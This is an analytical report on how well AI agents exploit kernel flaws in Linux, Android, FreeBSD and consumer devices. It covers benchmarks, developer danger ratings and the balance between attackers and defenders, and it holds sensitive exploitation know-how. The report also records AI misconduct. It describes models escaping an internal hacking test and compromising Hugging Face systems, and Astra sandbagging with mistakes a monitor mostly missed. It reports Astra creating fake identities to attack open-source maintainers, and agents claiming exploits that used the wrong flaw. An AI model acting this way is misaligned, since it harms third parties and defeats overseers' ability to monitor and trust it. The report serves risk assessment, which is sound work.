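When stronger models fail, they more often do so after causing a crash. Without a proof of concept, Opus 4.6 failed 11 of the Linux tasks in KEX-bench, but in seven of those it had already triggered a kernel fault or reached the vulnerable code. The same was true of 12 of GPT-5.4's 20 failures.

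The usual obstacle is memory layout. The kernel keeps pools of memory blocks of various sizes and allocates them as programs need them. If a flaw lets an attacker write just past the end of one block, the result depends on the next block, which might hold a record of someone's access rights or might be empty. If the flaw involves a block the kernel has already released, the attacker has to get suitable data into it before another program takes it.

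The attacker must arrange all this without seeing the memory. Other programs use the same pools, so an arrangement that works once may fail the next time. All 11 combinations of agent and model failed one KEX-bench task for this reason, even with a proof of concept. The agents could trigger the flaw but could not keep the right data in place long enough to learn the kernel's address.

Agents do much better when a flaw gives them a useful ability almost directly. On Windows, they had more success with flaws that allowed a direct write to kernel memory. The flaw in the Samsung television was an extreme example.

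The type of memory error matters even at the triggering stage. Excluding flaws that depend on timing, GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 13 of the 15 flaws that involved access beyond the end of a block of memory, but only 36 of the 60 that involved memory the kernel had already released. An agent can often find the first type by checking a size, while the second requires it to follow a piece of data's lifetime through different parts of the kernel.

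#### Timing

Race conditions were the clearest weakness for agents in Patch-to-PoC. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered seven of the 24 flaws that involved a race, or 29%, compared with 64% of the other flaws. The Android agent also often struggled with races when it moved from triggering flaws to exploiting them.

Race conditions don't suit an agent's usual cycle of trying, reading the result and trying again. If the program mistimes the attempt, often nothing happens, so the agent can't tell whether it was close or its theory was wrong. A debugger may not help much either, because pausing the kernel changes the timing.

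Wang and colleagues add two general reasons why kernels are hard to attack. A small change in a kernel's version or settings can require a different attack, and a crash leaves little information without special tools. The harnesses in Patch-to-PoC and KEX-bench supplied some of those tools, along with detailed crash reports. An agent attacking a locked phone directly would have much less information, so attackers practise on a copy of the system first.

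#### Stopping too soon

Some failures come more from stopping early than from a lack of technical skill. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. This is partly why Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Many KEX-bench attempts also ended well before the agent had used up its tool calls.

A harness can correct some of this by telling the agent to continue. Jang and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on five Windows tasks it had failed, doubling the limit to 600 tool calls and telling it to persist. It solved one of the five, at call 317.

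### When an expert had to step in

People can sometimes get an agent past such an obstacle with a single idea. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that won $10,000 from kernelCTF. The agent used Opus 4.6, and the attack exploited a flaw that had been in Linux for over four years.

The agent did much of the early work. It picked out related functions in the kernel's networking code and ran a fuzzer on them until the kernel crashed. It then traced the crash to a race condition and wrote a proof of concept, which took several hours and many failed attempts but no human effort.

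The agent got stuck on the exploit. The flaw made the kernel release the same block of memory twice, but a built-in check stopped the attacking program before it could take over the block. The agent spent two days trying to get around this check before a human expert realised that an unrelated part of the kernel could delay the second release long enough for the attack to work. The agent also tried to fill the block with data that the kernel always stores in a different pool. An expert would have ruled that out immediately, but the agent learned it only by failing. After the expert corrected both mistakes, the agent finished the exploit.

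Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a well-defended Linux kernel still need human expertise at critical steps. Their evidence is one exploit built with Opus 4.6, which can't show that the same is true of newer models. Without expert hints, GPT-5.6 Sol later built 17 Android exploits, some using methods that Shehada and Qian had not seen before, but it failed with 21 other flaws, often at a similar stage. A fairer conclusion is that agents can now exploit many flaws without expert help, but can still exploit more with it.

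Besides the one decisive idea, the agent in the kernelCTF case had help that an amateur could not have supplied. The team gave it a collection of exploitation techniques, some of them unpublished, and guided it through the harder steps.

#### Was the FreeBSD exploit easier?

Bajaj and colleagues contrast their experience with a widely reported success on FreeBSD, a free operating system used mainly on servers. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) describes how Claude turned a publicly known kernel flaw into an attack that gained root over a network, without needing prior access to the machine. Developing the attack took about eight hours. Claude was working for around four of them, and the person in charge was away for much of the time. Claude wrote two different versions of the attack, and both worked on the first try.

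Bajaj and colleagues argue that this was possible because FreeBSD has weaker defences. It does not use KASLR by default, and they say it also lacks stack canaries, which are secret values the kernel places in memory to detect an overflow before it can do harm.

Calif agrees on the main point and says that FreeBSD made the work easier than a modern Linux kernel would have. But its account of the second defence is narrower, saying only that the canaries did not cover the kind of data that the flaw affected. Either way, the attack did not have to overcome either defence. One reader of Calif's post compared the attack to exploits from the 1990s.

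The result was not trivial, although the objection is correct about the defences. Claude had to build a test system, correct its own mistakes about the memory layout and keep the server running during the attack. It also had some guidance. Many of the person's 44 messages were questions or requests for a better write-up, but in others the person rejected a plan that would not work remotely or pointed Claude to an earlier exploit as a model.

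The FreeBSD case is therefore good evidence that an agent can do the practical work of exploitation when the defences are weak. This is relevant to consumer devices because many have defences closer to FreeBSD's than to those of a fully updated Linux server. The television that Codex attacked had an old kernel and an unprotected driver, though a recent Pixel or iPhone is a much harder target.

### What the benchmarks leave out

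None of the four benchmarks includes a phone, television or other consumer device. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android. KEX-bench covers Windows, but only Microsoft's own drivers, and its Linux tasks use the standard kernel without the drivers that chip makers add. The flaw in the Samsung television was in one of those added drivers.

Much of this missing software is also closed, so an agent has to work without the source code. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents were poor at spotting flaws in the raw machine code of Windows drivers. The agents did better with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something resembling source code, and better still when the decompiled code had meaningful names. Even so, most of the flaws they suggested were false alarms, and a person had to sort through them.

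Physical devices cause further trouble. When the same researchers studied the built-in software of small electronic devices, the agent asked them to buy a tool for recording Bluetooth signals, recommended models, and needed someone to operate the equipment. In one case it reported a serious weakness in a device's encryption, then found from the recorded signals that the device never used that part of the code. An agent with only the software could not have discovered this mistake. A benchmark that runs entirely in virtual machines avoids all these difficulties and the risk of permanently breaking the device.

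The benchmarks also start from known flaws, so they can't measure how often an agent would find a new one. Bajaj and colleagues give some evidence that agents can find new flaws. With Opus 4.6, they found several in the core of Apple's operating systems, including one that any program could trigger and that had been in macOS since September 2023. They also found around 200 distinct crashes in Linux, and more than 20 of the underlying bugs now have CVE numbers. They don't say how many of these bugs could be used to gain root access.

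*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a test that is closer to a real attacker's task. The model had to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and the testers had neither planted a flaw nor chosen a route. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but the model failed more than a third of Irregular's easy tasks when nobody told it where the flaw was.

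## How do AI developers test this capability and set danger levels?

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack, partly to decide what safeguards it needs. Public benchmarks have become less useful because the best models get close to full marks on some and may remember the flaws from their training data. Anthropic and OpenAI now rely more on private tests against current software. Success on these tests is stronger evidence of hacking ability, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

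### What goes into a test

A test result depends on the target, tools, safeguards, grading method and number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much these choices matter.

In one test, Astra had to find new flaws in a web browser and use them to break in. It succeeded after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so the result looked stronger than it was. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version.

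Astra also had the browser's source code, debuggers, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Someone with a better harness or more time might get better results from the same model, so OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound.

Developers usually loosen or switch off the safeguards for these tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Astra completed 2.4% of one set of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its ordinary safeguards, and 92% under the looser ones for approved security professionals. But testing without full safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

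Grading is difficult even when a program can verify that an attack worked. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then took control through a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI acknowledges that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score, so it built a second version of the test from 20 browser flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test.

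A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it held back in its hacking tests, but the result does make a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe.

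### How extra attempts change the score

If a model has a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five attempts and 88% for 20. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures for the same model.

Real flaws differ in difficulty, which makes the effect harder to predict. The last column of this invented example shows a model that has a 20% chance with half of the flaws and no chance with the other half:

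| Attempts at each flaw | Flaws exploited if all are equally hard | Flaws exploited if half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

The two models look identical when each gets one attempt, but the second can never exploit more than half of the flaws, however many attempts it gets. In KEX-bench, repeated attempts helped much more on Linux than on Windows.

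A good report gives both the average success rate and the number of tasks solved at least once. Irregular reported both when it tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

The stage of the attack determines which figure matters more. Someone building an exploit on a virtual phone can fail 19 times and keep the version that works on the twentieth try. There may be only one chance to use it on a victim's phone, because a failed attempt can crash the phone and alert the owner.

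Extra attempts also cost money. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

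### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 exploited them successfully twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete the attack.

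The 181 successes count attempts rather than distinct flaws, so a few easy flaws might account for many of them. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Still, a rise from two to 181 in a repeated experiment is far too large to be luck.

The target was easier to attack than a real browser because it was a test program that imitated part of Firefox and lacked the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues write elsewhere in the post that all their exploits worked on fully hardened systems with every defence switched on, but their footnote about Firefox contradicts this.

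#### A thousand open-source projects

Another test covers roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that looks for crashes in open-source software. Anthropic runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where these projects accept data. It grades the worst crash on a scale from one (a basic crash) to five (complete control over what the program does next).

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level one in 150 to 175 cases and level two in about 100, but level three only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels and a few at levels three and four. It reached level five on ten fully updated targets.

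Ten out of 7,000 is a tiny fraction, but these projects had already been through years of automated testing, and the model had only one attempt at each entry point. None of this measures privilege escalation directly, because the targets are ordinary programs and libraries.

#### Linux, with and without a foothold

Anthropic's Linux test is closer to the attacks on phones and televisions. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use each one to gain root access, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

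That is at least 21 of the original 100, a much higher share than the same model achieved on ExploitGym's kernel tasks with two hours per task. Extra time may not explain the whole gap, because the flaws were also different. The model may also have benefited from remembering published work, since Carlini and colleagues noticed that it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to exploit a flaw. The two exploits they describe in detail required a special permission that most well-defended machines deny to ordinary users.

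The model did much worse without a foothold. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences. The result suggests that the difficulty of getting a first foothold may still protect the owner of a phone or television, even when privilege escalation has become easy.

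Mythos Preview had an easier time with FreeBSD, where it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave it root access over a network, with no help after the first request. Carlini and colleagues add that an outside company had to guide Opus 4.6 through an exploit for the same flaw. They are probably referring to Calif's experiment.

They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to a test of beginners. But the engineers worked at the company that made the model, and Anthropic doesn't say how many tried and failed.

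#### Proof that outsiders can't read yet

When Anthropic published these results in April 2026, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Publishing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports and exploits, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A fingerprint shows that Anthropic had a particular file on that date, but not that the file contains a working exploit.

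Anthropic also hired security professionals to check the model's bug reports. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. This supports the claim that the flaws are serious, but it doesn't show how many the model could exploit.

Anthropic responded to the results by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

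OpenAI connects its test results to fixed danger levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two of them for cybersecurity, and a model reaches a level by meeting either of its two conditions:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Protect the model from theft, and have strong safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
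| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for this level |

The definitions leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI gives no number for "many" systems and no test for whether a target counts as well defended. The company sells the model, sets the threshold and runs most of the tests. It also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold: an internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

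This version of the framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September.

The danger levels are meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Breaking into a family's television does far less harm than that, so we can infer little from a rating below Critical about whether a model could do it.

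OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, for example, because it could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Shehada and Qian's agent used the same model to build its 17 Android exploits. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating because the agent started from known flaws and attacked software without the fixes. Many people's phones also lack fixes for known flaws, so their owners are exposed to models well below the Critical level.

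### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models' scores in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player has to find a piece of text hidden behind a security flaw, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company then began planning as if every new model might reach the High level.

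In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. The main tests it used for this level were capture-the-flag exercises and the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench. Neither is a good guide to a model's skill with kernels. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, solved few of KEX-bench's Linux tasks without a proof of concept. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because they are too easy for newer models.

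#### The kernel test

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The most relevant evidence is a test on the kernel of a well-defended operating system.

OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard tools and a goal. OpenAI's experts could check the model's results and stop it if it did something unsafe, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit that gave an ordinary account root access.

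If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra found a flaw by itself and exploited it without expert advice, which goes further than the other cases of privilege escalation on a well-defended system. Calif's specialists helped with the M5 Mac exploit, and Shehada and Qian told their agent which flaws to attack.

But OpenAI withholds the operating system's name, its configuration and the details of the exploit to protect people who haven't received a fix. It also doesn't say how many times it ran the test. Its two accounts differ on what Astra did. *Path to Astra* reports that the model combined several vulnerabilities to reach root, while the system card reports that it needed only one. Chaining vulnerabilities is normally harder than exploiting one, so the difference matters for judging Astra's skill.

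The published evidence also falls short of the definition because it covers only one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems, although OpenAI may have tested others. Two further tests suggest that Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't settle this point. Astra broke into ten of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. In a benchmark on understanding programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

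OpenAI may simply have been cautious, which is sensible when the alternative is to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A Critical rating is also good advertising to security companies, so it is not purely an admission against OpenAI's interest.

#### Did OpenAI stop development?

The framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused only some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. By the time it rated Astra Critical, it had already concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. Outsiders had no chance to judge those safeguards first.

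#### GPT-6 Cyber

In November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. That would be far broader evidence about kernels than the single exploit OpenAI described for Astra. However, "helped" leaves unclear how much of the work people did, and the number of failed attempts is again missing.

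The gap on known flaws is smaller. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and Astra 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI ran its ExploitGym tests of Astra with no time limit and on a revised set of 869 tasks, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's.

### What outside evaluators could check

Irregular is the only outside evaluator whose results OpenAI cites in its assessment of Astra's hacking ability. In Irregular's test on off-the-shelf software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In some of them, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

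Irregular therefore confirms a large improvement, but not the strongest part of OpenAI's claim, which is that Astra succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because the two companies define "hardened" differently, or because OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular did not. OpenAI has not named its targets, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

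The UK government's AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It found that Astra followed instructions about what to include in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability might help a model hide sandbagging, but the institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

It had limited time and could not complete the tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's system also failed to provide up to 80% of the reasoning summaries on long simulated hacking tasks. Without those summaries, an evaluator may know that an attack worked but not how the model found it or whether the model cheated.

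Other outside tests looked at whether Astra stays within its instructions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving these results out of its launch announcement. In the simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to attack open-source maintainers. The results are relevant to how far the model should be trusted with its abilities, but not to whether it can exploit a kernel.

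The makers of the affected software can best check the kernel and browser results. OpenAI has sent them reports and proposed fixes. Once they publish the fixes, independent specialists can judge how hard the flaws were to find and exploit.

### Do developers test phones, televisions and routers?

No AI developer appears to have published a regular test on consumer devices that gives the number of devices, the number of attempts and the success rate. Several have reported individual results:

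- Irregular's challenges included mobile phones, but the published results don't say how many phones Astra attacked or whether it gained root.
- Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found flaws in phone firmware that let them root smartphones. The only phone exploit in their list of fingerprints is a way past the lock screen, which is a different kind of attack.
- OpenAI found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system with GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). It did not name the system or describe an exploit.

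Tests on Linux are the best substitute, because Android phones and many televisions use a Linux kernel. But these tests can easily overstate the danger to a modern phone. Android's permission restrictions blocked many of the attempts by Shehada and Qian's agent, and they could also stop a model that gains root on desktop Linux from doing so on a phone.

Developers' tests probably underestimate the risk to older and cheaper devices. They focus on well-defended targets, where a new model might cause a disaster. A model could fail all of Irregular's hardest challenges and still exploit a flaw as simple as the one in the Samsung television.

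Browser tests mainly concern gaining an initial foothold on a device. They are relevant to televisions too, since hdbreaker got into one through its browser. But an exploit for the latest browser still has to get past whatever isolates the browser from the rest of the device, and that isolation varies by manufacturer.

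## Does the capability help defenders or attackers of consumer devices more?

Defenders and attackers can use the same agents to find and exploit flaws, but a flaw that a defender finds still endangers a device's owner until the fix arrives. The agents therefore help defenders most with software that updates quickly, such as browsers. Phones often get fixes months late, and many televisions and routers stop getting them, so attackers currently have the advantage on those devices.

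### The defenders' case

A manufacturer has the source code, the test devices and the engineers who wrote the software, while an attacker may have none of these. The manufacturer can also run an agent and fix the flaws it finds before a product goes on sale and attackers can exploit them.

Browser developers already fix some flaws so quickly that they may never reach the version most people use. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, three of which were fixed within days of being introduced.

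A single fix can also spoil several attacks. OpenAI's safety testers used AI to help find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin. OpenAI says that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the fix, and that nobody demonstrated a working Firefox attack at the event.

Agents can also show a phone maker which of thousands of fixes are urgent. By September, 5,031 Linux flaws already had CVE numbers from 2026. Shehada and Qian point out that their Android pipeline could help defenders screen fixes, reproduce flaws and check that a fix still works after it is copied into an older kernel. Their agent screened 33 months of Linux flaws and triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app, for about $2,300 in model fees. A phone maker could stop there, because it doesn't need a working exploit to decide to fix a flaw quickly.

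### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI tried the defenders' approach on a large scale in October 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the company's automated search for privilege-escalation flaws in Linux, in which agents wrote an exploit and a patch for each flaw. The search cost $1.2 million in model fees.

One group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that a user with few rights can reach, about 7% of the code, and a second group looked for flaws there. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw on a virtual machine, then tried to turn the most promising ones into root exploits with the normal protections of a desktop Linux system switched on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives these counts:

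| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Of the 948: already fixed in Linux by the end of the analysis | 61 |
| Of the 948: fix prepared but not yet in the main version | 43 |
| Of the 948: already under public discussion | 299 |

The agents failed to reproduce 584 of the suspected flaws, but these were not all false alarms. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes 3% of the failures, or about 18, to incorrect analysis by the model. It doesn't explain the rest, but some flaws might need hardware that a virtual machine lacks.

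In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. This kind of error is more worrying for defenders, because a patch for the assigned flaw would have left the one actually exploited open. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw.

The title of OpenAI's post overstates what Linux users have gained so far. OpenAI wrote 948 patches, but the published counts don't show how many of them the kernel's developers have accepted. By early November, OpenAI had sent the developers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws. Its researchers review each one before sending it. TechRadar also remarks that the post reads like marketing for an unreleased model, though it adds that nobody should ignore the results.

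The benefit to phone owners is harder to estimate. OpenAI chose Linux partly because Android uses it, but the agents attacked a desktop system, and many of the 948 flaws are probably useless against a phone.

### More reports than people can check

OpenAI sends these patches through Patch the Planet, which it started in June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source developers. One of the first participants was cURL, which many connected devices use to transfer data. In early work on 19 projects, Trail of Bits' engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of security issues, and the engineers got dozens of patches accepted.

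OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the project, but it admits that its models produce "a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits therefore has an engineer reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and reassess each flaw's severity before a developer sees it. This is a sensible way to protect volunteers' time, but the project can grow only as fast as Trail of Bits can supply experts.

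Developers who get reports without that kind of filter describe a much worse experience. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer for Linux's memory management code, gave up some of his duties because he received so many poor AI-written patches. He said they made up about half of what he saw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He had earlier complained about 1,000 bad submissions landing on two or three people. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed".

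Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is more hopeful. In November he passed on a report that fixes were outpacing new bug reports in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by other software. He wrote that AI had driven much of the recent fixing. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* notes that he thought most other areas of the kernel had not reached that point.

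Both men could be right, since they are describing different parts of the kernel. BPF shows that AI-assisted fixing can keep up with AI-assisted searching, at least for a while. But if too many bad patches drive reviewers away, good fixes will be delayed too. The engineer Greg Dahlman similarly argues in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that AI has made flaws much easier to find and report, but has not made fixing them easier or faster to the same degree.

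### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

If attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, each fix probably deprives an attacker of a flaw they could have exploited. But if there are so many flaws that the two groups rarely find the same ones, defenders could fix hundreds and leave attackers almost unaffected.

OpenAI's counts suggest that its discoveries overlap a lot with other people's. By the end of the ten-day analysis, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Other people had therefore found 38% of the flaws without OpenAI's help. The remaining 588 match the number of previously unknown flaws that NDTV reported. However, people who report flaws publicly may search differently from criminals, so the overlap with attackers' discoveries could be smaller.

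Many flaws also seem to remain undiscovered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 Linux escalation exploits by June. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a summary in Spanish, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July for $513,690, and the October run covered 948 flaws. OpenAI spent more than twice as much in October as in July, but the cost per exploit fell from about $3,100 to $1,279. Each new model has so far found many flaws that earlier searches missed, so one big search won't be enough for defenders. They also need access to each new model before attackers get something equally good.

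#### Is it still worth keeping a flaw secret?

Developers normally keep a reported flaw secret briefly while they prepare a fix. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, said in April that he was tempted to drop the secrecy for flaws found with AI, because others could find them just as easily. Dahlman replied that the secrecy lasts two weeks at most, much less time than it takes to train a new model, so a secret flaw shared with an AI is unlikely to reach others through a new model before the secrecy ends.

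Dahlman's answer deals with leaks through training, but not with Stanley's stronger point that two people can ask similar models to search the same code. The overlap in OpenAI's results supports that point. Secrecy can still help, because even a few days can be enough to prepare an update for a browser or a desktop computer. But two weeks of secrecy make little difference for a phone that gets the fix six months later.

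Secrecy can also fail without AI. Developers had planned to keep Dirty Frag secret until 12 May, but another developer, who goes by Trevor, noticed a related flaw in a public code change and published it on 7 May. Trevor told iTnews that they had not used AI in the search and that nobody had asked them to keep quiet.

### How long a fix takes to reach a phone

Shehada and Qian measured the patch delay for the 17 flaws their agent had exploited on Android. They counted the time from when each fix appeared in Linux to when it reached Android's shared kernel branches, and to when it reached Google's Pixel firmware.

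| | Shared kernel branches | Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes measured | 201 | 8 |
| Median delay | 21.5 days | 181 days |
| Still missing after 30 days | 39.3% | 100% |
| Still missing after 60 days | 25.4% | 100% |
| Still missing after 90 days | 8.5% | 87.5% |
| Still missing after 180 days | 0% | 50% |

Each measurement covers one flaw on one branch or phone model, so the same flaw can appear several times, and the eight Pixel measurements cover only six flaws. The true median could easily be a month or two above or below 181 days, but the basic finding is more certain because none of the eight fixes arrived within 60 days.

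The table also leaves out fixes that had not yet arrived. When Shehada and Qian included the shared branches that still lacked a fix, the median rose to at least 71.4 days. On the Pixels, nine more combinations of flaw and phone were still unfixed in the latest firmware they checked, and half of those had lacked a fix for 154 days or more.

An attacker who waits for a flaw to get a CVE number starts a little later. From that date, the median delay for the eight Pixel fixes was 149.5 days. Most of the delay came after the fixes had entered Google's shared code, so Google could shorten it considerably without help from Linux developers. In one case, a branch with the fix was available on 1 July, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older branch through three firmware releases, until at least 15 September.

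Shehada and Qian measured only Google's Pixel phones. Other manufacturers may well take longer, because they depend on Google, which develops Android, for part of the process.

#### Why some fixes get left behind

Only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Google's Android Security Bulletins by the time Shehada and Qian finished their paper in October. A fix that isn't listed there may have to wait for the phone's next general kernel update. Three of the unlisted flaws had especially long delays. After each fix was ready for the phone's kernel, Google shipped four or five firmware releases without it.

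Publicity might help fixes reach phones sooner. For two widely publicised flaws, fixes reached the Pixels a median of 96 days after they were ready for the phones' kernels, compared with 161 days for the others. But this compares only three cases with five, and the publicised flaws may have differed in other ways. Publicity also did not guarantee a quick fix, since one flaw was still unfixed 44 days after someone published an exploit demonstrated on a Pixel 10 Pro.

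Defenders could gain most from the agents by using them to check Linux fixes. Google could run a similar pipeline on every fix as it appears, and treat any flaw that an app can trigger as urgent, whether or not it is in a bulletin. The cost would be tiny compared with that of developing a phone. But Google would still have to test the fix with mobile carriers and ship it, and owners would still have to install it.

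#### Speed or price?

Agents make exploits both faster and cheaper to build. Which of the two matters more depends on how quickly a device gets its fixes.

Suppose an expert needs 30 days to build an exploit from a public fix and an agent needs one. If the fix takes 181 days to reach a phone, the agent gives an attacker 180 days to use the exploit instead of 151. This is worse for the owner, but the phone would have been exposed for five months anyway. If the fix takes 21 days, the expert finishes too late to attack, while the agent gives the attacker 20 days. Faster exploits therefore do the most damage to manufacturers that update quickly, because their updates no longer reach phones before an exploit is ready.

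On slower devices, the price of an exploit matters more. The hacking competitions Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux escalation exploit, and OpenAI uses those prizes to value its 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. That total means little, because no buyer would pay full price for hundreds of similar exploits. The cost of $1,279 per exploit is more informative, though it excludes salaries and computers. An attack that once made sense only against a politician or a journalist could become affordable against ordinary people.

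OpenAI also tested the pipeline on a version of the well-defended kernel from Google's kernelCTF programme and built 21 privilege-escalation exploits for $32,936. The programme had accepted only 26 such zero-day exploits from all participants in 2026.

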